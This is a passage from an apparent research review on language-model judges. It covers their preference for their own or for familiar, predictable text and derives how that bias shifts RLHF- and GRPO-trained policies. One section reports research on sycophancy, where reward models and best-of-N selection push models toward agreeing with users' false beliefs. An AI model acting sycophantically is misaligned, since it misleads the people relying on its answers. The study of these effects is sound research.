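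The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their analysis excludes both models, one of which had the largest measured self-preference of any judge. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the Arena data contained no answers by those models, so the researchers could not compare how they judged their own text with how they judged others'.

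Noise in the human ratings could also explain part of the difference. Suppose people would choose the more predictable answer 80% of the time if they read carefully, but choose at random in a fifth of the pairs. Their recorded rate would be 74%. A judge that responded to predictability as careful readers do, but chose at random less often than the human raters, would then appear to overvalue it.

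Awuni and colleagues found a similar link in their study of family preference, which used somewhat newer models. Judges gave answers from their own family an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), and answers from other families −1.38 (about 4). After controls for quality, length and other features, belonging to the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of winning the judge's support by about 1.35. When the researchers also controlled for how probable each answer was to the judge, this figure fell to about 1.12, and the regression coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

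Some other property could make an answer both easier for models in the same family to predict and more appealing to them, so we can't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Awuni and colleagues computed likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer, so they may have captured the style of openings better than that of whole answers. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the judges' choices, but it was not designed to detect particular habits such as bulleted lists or hedging.

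To compare answers of similar familiarity, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers by perplexity under each judge and looked at the most familiar quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, it should have vanished there. It nearly did on IFEval and HealthBench, with ratios of 0.94 and 1.03, but on LiveCodeBench the ratio was still 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiarity still varies within that quarter, however, and a judge's own answers may have been the most familiar ones in it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

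With code, though, a judge may also pass its own failed programs, whatever their style, because it misread the task the same way when writing and when judging. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. Some of a judge's apparent attraction to its own text may therefore be difficulty finding the mistakes in it.

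Results on the HealthBench criteria are mixed on whether judges' bias toward their own text depends more on style than on content. Judges were no more biased toward themselves on criteria about communication quality than on criteria about accuracy. But among criteria under the benchmark's communication theme, the odds that a judge gave undeserved credit rose by a further factor of 6.5 when it had written the text itself, though the uncertainty range is very wide, from about 1.1 to 38.

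Chae and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Models chose story elements from a fixed list, and their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A model's own selection should therefore have been the most familiar to it, but judges did not favor their own selections once labels were removed and the confounds controlled. However, all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences, and the researchers did not measure how probable each judge found the resulting sets. If judges respond to familiar wording, they would be expected to show no self-preference here, because no model had written any of the sentences.

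### Training and the preference for predictable prose

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes the model's prose more predictable. If it also taught the model to reward predictable prose when judging, judges would favor the kind of writing that assistants already produce. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two open families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. OLMo-2 goes from a base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and ends with DPO. At every stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made, and also served as a judge.

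Training changed the models' writing considerably. The researchers measured each story's surprise as its average negative log-likelihood per token. Stories from OLMo-2's trained stages were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising to the other family's base model than stories from OLMo-2's base stage. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning.

Training also made each family's own writing more familiar to it. For every story, the researchers subtracted the surprise under the family's base model from the surprise under its final model, so a negative number means training made the story more familiar. For OLMo-2, the averages were +0.43 for stories from the base stage, −0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and −0.57 after DPO. For Zephyr, they were +0.24, −0.14 and −0.33. The order was the same in all ten prompts. The figures for the base and final stages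 are somewhat exaggerated, because those two models scored their own stories, which are easy for them to predict. But OLMo-2's two middle stages followed the same order, and neither scoring model had written their stories.

As judges, the models changed much less. Each read 200 pairs of stories by the other family and gave a probability that one or the other was better, averaged over both orders of presentation. Nik Khah and Bahreini then fitted

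$$p=a+b\,\Delta s+c\,\Delta\ell$$

where p is the probability of choosing a given story, Δs is how much more surprising it is than its rival, and Δℓ is the difference in the logarithm of their lengths. A negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable story. With b at −0.057 and a typical difference of 0.40 nats, predictability is worth about 2.3 percentage points.

That was the value of b for OLMo-2's base model. It was −0.048 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.064 after DPO and −0.069 at the end of training. The values for Zephyr's judges were slightly positive, at +0.024, +0.023 and +0.076. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

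Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers calculated afterward how much the judge's preference could have grown without their detecting it. The 95% upper bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The base OLMo-2 judge's whole preference was about 2.6 points on an average pair by the same measure, so training could have doubled it undetected. These bounds may be too low because there were so few prompts.

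Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, and models at later stages wrote more predictable stories. A judge that preferred stories by better-trained models would therefore seem to prefer predictability. When the researchers controlled for training stage, the slopes of some OLMo-2 judges changed sign. They concluded that they had not detected the predicted growth and could not tell whether the judges preferred more or less predictable stories.

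The researchers then tried to make pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality, using only Zephyr's final model as the writer. Asking it for an improbable story made no difference. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, raised surprise by 0.77 nats but damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". Reading blind, the two researchers scored four of these stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and gave all four ordinary counterparts a 5. Selecting stories that happened to be less predictable produced a smaller difference of 0.18 nats, and two of the four they read had serious breaks in logic. Across both methods, the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, so they never ran the judges on these pairs.

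The failure also affects how to interpret the other studies. If less predictable stories are often worse, a judge that favors predictable ones may be right to do so. Neither Wataoka and colleagues nor Awuni and colleagues varied predictability while holding quality fixed.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's results also conflict less with those studies than they seem to. No judge in their experiment read stories by models from its own family, so the experiment did not test self-preference or family preference. The researchers also measured predictability with base models, whereas the earlier analyses used the judge's own probabilities. A story can be predictable to a base model without being especially familiar to a particular judge. The results are still evidence against the idea that post-training gives judges a strong general preference for predictable prose, at least in small models that judge fiction.

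Training had clearer effects on other judgments. When asked which story was "more creative" instead of "better", the base models chose an intact story over a scrambled copy 95% and 88% of the time. OLMo-2's trained judges did no better than chance, and Zephyr's judge after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the judges favored the intact story when asked which was "better". Training also strengthened the judges' preference for longer stories under the "creative" wording. In a reward for creative writing, one word in the judge's prompt could matter more than any preference for familiar text.

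### A style common to chat models

Nik Khah and Bahreini also checked how much of the familiarity was specific to each family by repeating the before-and-after comparison with the other family's models scoring the stories. The two families' results for individual stories were strongly correlated, at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's, so much of what is familiar to one trained model is also familiar to the other. Subtracting the other family's result from each story's score left a family-specific part, which made up 0.69 of the 1.02 nats separating OLMo-2's least and most familiar stages, but only 0.26 of Zephyr's 0.57. A judge that rewarded familiarity would therefore pull a policy partly toward its own family's prose and partly toward chatbot prose in general, in proportions that depend on the family.

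A judge that wrote none of the texts can provide evidence that judges overvalue the general style of language models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by human users of a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them.

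| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories similarly, giving AI stories significantly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge, Llama, gave AI stories significantly higher marks on all 11 qualities, and full marks to every AI story on six of them. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result is better evidence of a preference for a style that models share.

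The size of the preference depends on the quality being rated. For novelty, the judge's gap between AI and human stories was 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 for people. For overall creativity, it was 0.10, about the same as people's 0.11. That small gap was statistically significant because the judge's marks hardly varied, and it might have been larger if fewer stories had scored at the top of the scale.

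The comparison has other weaknesses. The human and AI authors wrote from different sets of prompts. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, and all could choose to read an Italian version. The AI authors translated their own stories, while Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Anyone who read in Italian therefore saw both sets of stories in a model's wording, which could have hidden a difference in style that the judge detected.

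The judge's marks for all 11 qualities also fell as perplexity rose, most clearly for originality and novelty, where one might expect unpredictable text to do well. This fits the familiarity explanation. But among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and reversed, although those stories' marks varied little. In training, all the candidate answers come from a model. A judge may strongly prefer chatbot prose to human prose and still have little basis for choosing between two samples from the same chatbot. Such a judge would push a policy toward the general chatbot style, but push less once the policy had adopted it.

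However, shared style cannot explain family preference. If all judges overrate chatbot style equally, the excess cancels out when Awuni and colleagues compare judges, so the 6.7 percentage points they found must come from something that differs between judges. For the same reason, their method would miss a preference that every judge shares, however large.

### Values from pretraining

Judges can also differ in which content they score highly. The best evidence comes from reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work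 with this method had found two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, that differed in their top answers. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

To test whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "capability") from communion (relationships, as in "friends" or "love"). They tested 27 positive and 27 negative versions of the question. On the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward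 certain words. The effect was of medium size. Both groups had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, but Llama's top ten included 2.3 agency words on average, and Gemma's included none.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models using a score that multiplies the difference in a word's log-probability (Llama minus Gemma) by its average probability under the two models. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the score is 2.08 × 0.225, or 0.47. Weighting by average probability keeps words that neither model is likely to produce from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

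To test whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and either of the others. Another research group's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

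One-word answers are very different from the essays and advice that judges usually score, and a reward model is different from a chat model prompted to act as a judge. Inherited values are also hard to separate from a preference for familiar text. The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to the kind of words that Llama itself was relatively likely to produce, and either explanation could account for this.

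These results mean that the judge may not be the only model whose preferences shape a policy in training. If a developer collects labels from GPT-4o and fits a Gemma-based reward model to them, the policy may take on some of Gemma's preferences along with GPT-4o's. Replacing GPT-4o with a different judge would leave Gemma's influence in place.

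## How a small preference for familiar text changes the trained policy

If a judge gives slightly higher scores to text to which it assigns high probability, the effect on the trained policy depends on both the judge and the KL penalty. We can use the standard training objective to calculate this effect under idealized conditions, then examine how far real training departs from them.

### Raters who like typical text

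Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out the calculation for human raters. Psychologists have found that people like familiar, easily processed material and are readier to believe it. The researchers therefore proposed that raters reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good:

$$r=q+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here q is the answer's true quality, and the familiarity weight α sets how much typicality adds to the reward. The answer's probability under the reference policy stands in for typicality, because pretraining leads a model to give ordinary prose a high probability. The formula omits a noise term that depends only on the prompt, because that term cancels out.

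For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula holds because the training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, so it is highest when the two coincide. Substituting the reward gives

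$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\cdot\exp(q/\beta)$$

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3, and cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. If α were zero, the three answers would keep their original proportions for any β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

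To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that predicted the more helpful answer from the difference in average log-likelihood per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 with likelihoods from GLM 4.5's. If two answers differed by one standard deviation in typicality, raters had about a 59% chance of finding the more typical one more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

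Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may be clearer or better organized, in which case α includes some legitimate credit for quality.

In four further preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. But the researchers measured probability under base models, not GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how much weight GPT-4 gives to familiar text when it acts as a judge.

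### Putting a judge into the formula

Zhang and colleagues did not consider a judge whose probabilities differ from the reference policy's, but their derivation extends to one with a single substitution. Let the reward be q + α log π_J, where π_J is the answer's probability under the judge J. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\pi_J^{\,\alpha/\beta}\cdot\exp(q/\beta)$$

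and multiplying and dividing by π_ref^(α/β) gives

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\cdot\left(\frac{\pi_J}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}\cdot\exp(q/\beta)$$

The factor of π_ref raised to a power concentrates the trained policy on answers that were already probable under the reference policy, as it does with human raters. The ratio π_J/π_ref gives more weight to answers that are more probable under the judge than under the reference policy, so it moves the trained policy toward the judge.

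Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good answers, A and B, equally often, but A is three times as probable as B under the judge. The power of π_ref is the same for both answers, so only the judge's probabilities change the odds. If α/β is 2, the odds of A over B go from 1:1 to 3²:1, or 9:1, and the trained policy chooses A 90% of the time. If α/β is 0.5, the odds become √3:1, and the policy chooses A 63% of the time.

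The narrowing and the movement toward the judge can also cancel. Suppose the reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the judge assigns them equal probability. With α/β at 2, the power of π_ref raises the odds of A from 1.5 to 3.375, and the ratio term multiplies them by 0.444, returning them to 1.5. A preference for familiar text therefore narrows a policy around its most common outputs only where the judge also assigns those outputs higher probability. When a model judges its own answers, as in DeepSeek's pipeline, the ratio is close to one and almost all of the effect is narrowing. When two developers use the same judge, the same π_J enters both formulas, so the argument also applies to similarity between models.

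### Answer length and the size of β

Zhang and colleagues fitted the estimate of 0.57 to the average log-likelihood per token, but these formulas use the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token answer. The estimate therefore cannot be used in them directly. If the judge's reward depends on the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is α/(βL) instead of α/β. With β = 0.1 and L = 200, that is about 0.03 instead of 5.7.

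The exponent now varies with length, so the optimal policy is no longer a simple power of the judge's distribution. But if two equally good answers start out equally likely, the odds in favor of the more familiar one are simply exp(αd/β), where d is the gap in average log-likelihood per token. With a gap of 0.1, the more familiar answer's tokens are about 10% more probable on average. The table shows how often the optimal policy would choose the more familiar answer if α were 0.57.

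| KL weight β | Gap of 0.01 per token | Gap of 0.1 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 63.9% |
| 0.01 | 63.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | almost 100% |

For comparison, the odds that Zhang and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 per token in HelpSteer. A single policy's answers to the same prompt probably vary less.

The value of α for a judge is much less certain. In Awuni and colleagues' study, controlling for familiarity lowered the family-preference coefficient by 0.183, and answers from the judge's own family were more familiar by 0.69 per token. If familiarity caused the whole reduction, α would be roughly 0.27, about half the human figure, and the 63.9% in the table would fall to 56.7%. Both estimates assume a reward on the Bradley–Terry scale. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 would have an α in different units, and the same β would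 constrain the policy more or less tightly.

At β = 0.001, the weight Cui and colleagues used, the formula predicts that almost any consistent difference in reward will determine the outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a policy trained to the optimum at that setting as having effectively a single solution. In practice, trained models usually keep more variety, so at very low β the formula predicts the direction of training better than its endpoint.

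### Quality differences and uneven rewards

Familiarity competes with everything else that the judge rewards. If A is more familiar than B by d per token, the logarithm of the odds changes by

$$\frac{\alpha d+(q_A-q_B)}{\beta}$$

The weight β divides both terms, so a weaker penalty magnifies differences in quality and familiarity equally. With α at 0.57, a familiarity gap of 0.1 is worth 0.057 of reward. If the less familiar answer is better by more than that, training raises its probability relative to the other answer at any value of β, and at a low β the policy almost always chooses it over the other. A quality difference of 0.057 is tiny on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a rater responding only to quality would choose the better answer 51.4% of the time. Familiarity should therefore matter mainly between nearly tied answers, which are common for stories or letters of condolence and rare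 for arithmetic.

The formula also assumes that the reward rises in proportion to log-likelihood. This is true by construction in on-policy distillation, but may not be true of a judge that gives marks or verdicts. Its marks may reach a ceiling, as Llama's often did for AI stories in the study by Tutone and colleagues. If the bonus for familiarity stops growing beyond some point, so does the pressure on the policy. A judge could also prefer fluent text to garbled text but mark down clichés. Training would then move the policy toward moderately predictable prose, but no further.

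Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rule that does not depend on the shape of the reward. Consider a trait that each answer either has or lacks, such as a closing summary, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that have it. At the optimum, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average among all answers. The trait becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀.

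Small values of β give great weight to the highest rewards, so a few top-scoring answers can reverse the direction in which training moves the policy. A judge might prefer predictable stories on average but give its highest marks to a handful of surprising ones. Training against that judge with a large β would make the policy more predictable, while a small β could make it less predictable.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled N ordinary responses per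 prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, so the average difference in reward predicted the direction of change. However, they tested agreement rather than familiarity, and they selected among finished answers without retraining the model.

### Traits that the policy rarely shows

The factor p(1 − p) in the rule from Shapira and colleagues is close to zero when almost none of the policy's answers have a trait, so the reward raises the trait's share only slightly. Suppose the judge's preference is strong enough to multiply a trait's odds by nine. A trait in half of the reference policy's answers rises to 90%. A trait in 1% of them rises only to 8%, and a trait in one answer out of 10,000 rises to about nine in 10,000.

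Sampling makes rare traits even harder to reinforce. If the policy writes eight answers per prompt, a trait found in one of every 10,000 answers appears in fewer than one group in a thousand, and the judge cannot reward it in the other groups. A judge's most distinctive habits may therefore have little effect on a policy that does not already share them, while habits the policy sometimes shows can spread quickly.

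Repeated training weakens this limit. If the developer makes the trained policy the new reference and trains again with the same judge and the same β, the odds grow ninefold again. A trait that began at 1% would rise to 8% after the first stage, 45% after the second and 88% after the third. Training in k such stages has the same optimum as training once with β divided by k, so the policy can move further overall than the penalty in a single stage would allow.

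### Narrowing without a preference for familiar text

A policy can also become narrower when the judge has no preference for familiar text. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split human raters 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model gives the majority's choice a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes this reward with no penalty gives that answer every time.

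A KL penalty prevents this extreme but passes on the reference policy's bias. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30 and the reward reproduces this exactly. With β at 1, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing apples by 7/3. If those odds start at 4 to 1, or 80%, they end at about 9 to 1, or 90%. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping training early reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the objective itself leads to a biased policy.

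The route to the optimum matters too, because training usually stops before reaching it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how probabilities change when training follows the gradient of the average reward. For two answers i and j,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20% and a reward of 1, and the remaining answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08, or 0.08, so the more common answer pulls ahead of the equally good one. It gains simply because the policy samples it more often.

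This calculation treats each answer as a separate option, but in a language model, an update to one answer also affects similar ones. It also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the reference. Still, Sinha and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a simple grid task. Four regions earned equal rewards, and a policy trained with GRPO concentrated on one of them despite a bonus for variety.

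Models that cannot represent the ideal policy may also come to produce a narrower range of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy would drop the invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. If the model cannot represent that policy, a small β favors the policy that gives valid answers most often, even if it gives only a few different ones.

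Increased repetition in a policy's text is therefore weak evidence that its judge rewards familiarity. A better test is whether the probability of the policy's text has risen more under the judge than under unrelated models, because the ratio π_J/π_ref is the only part of the formula that distinguishes what is familiar to one judge from what is familiar to another.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

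Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculated how GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects the final policy. They ignored the cap on update sizes and found the policies that further training would leave unchanged.

In groups of two, the higher-scoring answer has an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one −1, however small the gap. If a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, training settles at

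$$\pi(A)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)$$

where γ is the probability that A outscores B minus the probability that B outscores A. Suppose the judge always scores A higher by 0.01, so γ is 1. With β at 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library at the time, a policy that begins at 50% ends by choosing A 98% of the time. Under the standard objective, the same reward gap and the same β would take it only to 56%.

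Randomness in the judge's scores reduces the effect, but not to zero. If A outscores B only 52% of the time, γ is 0.04 and the policy settles at 71%. Because random errors cancel over many comparisons, even a weak preference consistently moves the policy in one direction.

In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ of the scores has the same effect as replacing the penalty weight β with βσ. If σ is 0.05, a β of 0.04 acts like one of 0.002. The penalty weakens further as the policy concentrates on one answer, because the scores then vary less. When answers differ widely in quality, σ is larger and a small bonus for familiarity has little effect, so the bonus is magnified most when the answers are nearly tied.

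GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the standard KL penalty, so the policy that GRPO converges to doesn't follow the exponential formula, and the 9-to-1 example doesn't apply exactly. Vojnovic and Yun show that developers can get a policy close to the standard optimum by using the standard penalty and leaving out the division.

### Log-likelihood as the whole reward

In the limiting case, the reward is only log-likelihood. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* to train writing models without a judge. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, froze a copy, and rewarded the model for text that was probable under the copy.

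With no penalty, the best strategy is always to choose the copy's most probable next token. Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under the copy. Choosing them in those proportions gives an average log-likelihood of −1.03, while always choosing the first gives −0.69. No mixture can do better than always choosing the most probable option, so the reward favors stock phrases over less expected wording. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias.

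On-policy distillation also uses the judge's log-likelihood, but it doesn't lead the policy to repeat one probable phrase. Its reward subtracts the policy's own log-probability, which rises as the policy repeats the phrase and cancels the gain from the judge finding it probable. The optimum is the judge's full distribution, including its variety.

Rewarding the total log-likelihood favors short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Wang and colleagues used the average per token, which removes that incentive but can favor repetition, since a repeated phrase is usually easy to predict. Averaging also makes the reward much weaker. With β at 0.001, rewarding the total would raise the reference distribution to the power of 1,001, while rewarding the average over 1,000 tokens would only square it. These figures don't account for GRPO's rescaling.

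The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a β of 0.001. During training, the model's next-token choices became less varied, and some of its answers became wordier and more repetitive. Yet it scored higher than the fine-tuned model it started from on eight of nine writing measures. On open-ended questions, for instance, its score rose from 73.7 to 79.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o assigned the scores, so the improvement could partly reflect their preference for predictable prose. The researchers had added an answer from the training dataset to each GRPO group, which may have limited the decline in variety.

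The reward tracked good writing poorly within a text. A panel of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o) picked the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. Those sentences had an average log-likelihood of −1.11 per token, slightly lower than the −1.08 for ordinary sentences. When the researchers selected the same number of sentences by log-likelihood, they recovered only 20.7% of the panel's choices.

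To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues separated what is probable in general from what is characteristic of good writing:

$$\log\pi_s=\log\pi_b+\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

Here π_s is the frozen writing model and π_b is the same model before fine-tuning. With extra weight on the ratio, except for tokens that the writing model already considered nearly certain, variety declined more slowly, all nine scores rose above those from plain log-likelihood, and the share of good sentences recovered increased to 35.8%.

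Using only the correction, without log-likelihood, brought all nine scores below those of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so predictability evidently carries some useful information about quality.

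## What trained policies have been shown to take from their judges

To test directly whether policies drift toward their judge's style, researchers could train copies of one policy under different judges, with the same prompts and settings and no judge-written text in the training data. If the judges' rewards cause this drift, each copy should end up writing more like its own judge than the other copies do.

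Log-likelihoods offer one way to measure this. Suppose that policy A trains under judge A and policy B under judge B, and let ℓ_J(P) be the average log-likelihood per token that judge J gives to policy P's answers. The quantity to watch is

$$D=\big[\ell_A(A)-\ell_B(A)\big]-\big[\ell_A(B)-\ell_B(B)\big]$$

D starts at zero, because both policies start as the same model, and becomes positive if they separate in the direction of their judges. Suppose judge A gives −0.70 to policy A's answers and −0.80 to policy B's, while judge B gives them −0.90 and −0.85. Judge A's score is higher than judge B's by 0.20 on policy A's answers and by 0.05 on policy B's, so D is 0.15. If training makes both policies more predictable to every model, or if one judge predicts all text better than the other, the effect cancels out. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a similar subtraction on their short stories to compare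 stages of training rather than judges.

A text can be familiar to a judge without resembling what the judge writes, so the test would also need the judges' own answers to the same prompts. Researchers could train a classifier to tell the two judges' answers apart, then run it on the policies' answers.

No published study seems to have trained one policy under several judges and compared the ordinary style of the results. Li and colleagues came close when they trained students by DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices, but their leakage score measures which student each judge favored, not how the students wrote. One obstacle is the amount of training required. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate GRPO runs under each judge as the strongest test of its judges, but because that would take several full training runs, it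 uses a tournament in which each judge picks the best of eight finished answers. Even the GRPO test would have measured the quality of the resulting policies rather than their style, as did the experiments that trained one policy under several judges.

### Experiments that changed the judge

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, with rubric rewards from either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the policies' answers between 0 and 1. Their main comparison of scoring formats contains 16 pairs of results that differ only in which judge supplied the rewards. The policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored higher in 15 of them, by 0.015 on average and never by more than 0.034.

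The stronger judge may have given better rewards. But the final grader came from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, so the small advantage could also mean that the policies had learned features that family scores highly. Quality scores can't separate these explanations, and the study did not measure style.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-32B. They kept the prompts, rubrics and training settings fixed and changed only the judge that decided whether an answer met each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark.

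| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training under each of the three judges improved the policy by a similar amount. When Sonnet graded the resulting policies, the one trained under Sonnet came last on both parts of Arena-Hard and tied for last on PLawBench. We might expect it to have done best if training had moved it toward Sonnet's preferences.

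This is only weak evidence against drift. Sonnet rewarded longer responses during training, so more of the trained policy's answers ran into the length limit, which may have lowered its score. The judges also had little room to apply their own tastes, because they all used the same rubrics, written by Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues trace only one change to a particular judge, the longer answers, and that is a change of form. They did not compare the policies' prose with the judges' own, so we can't tell whether the Sonnet-trained policy came to write more like Sonnet or only at greater length.

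*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) compares a language-model judge with a conventional reward model as the source of reward for creative writing, where style matters most, but it too reports only the quality of the results.

### A planted preference in the labels

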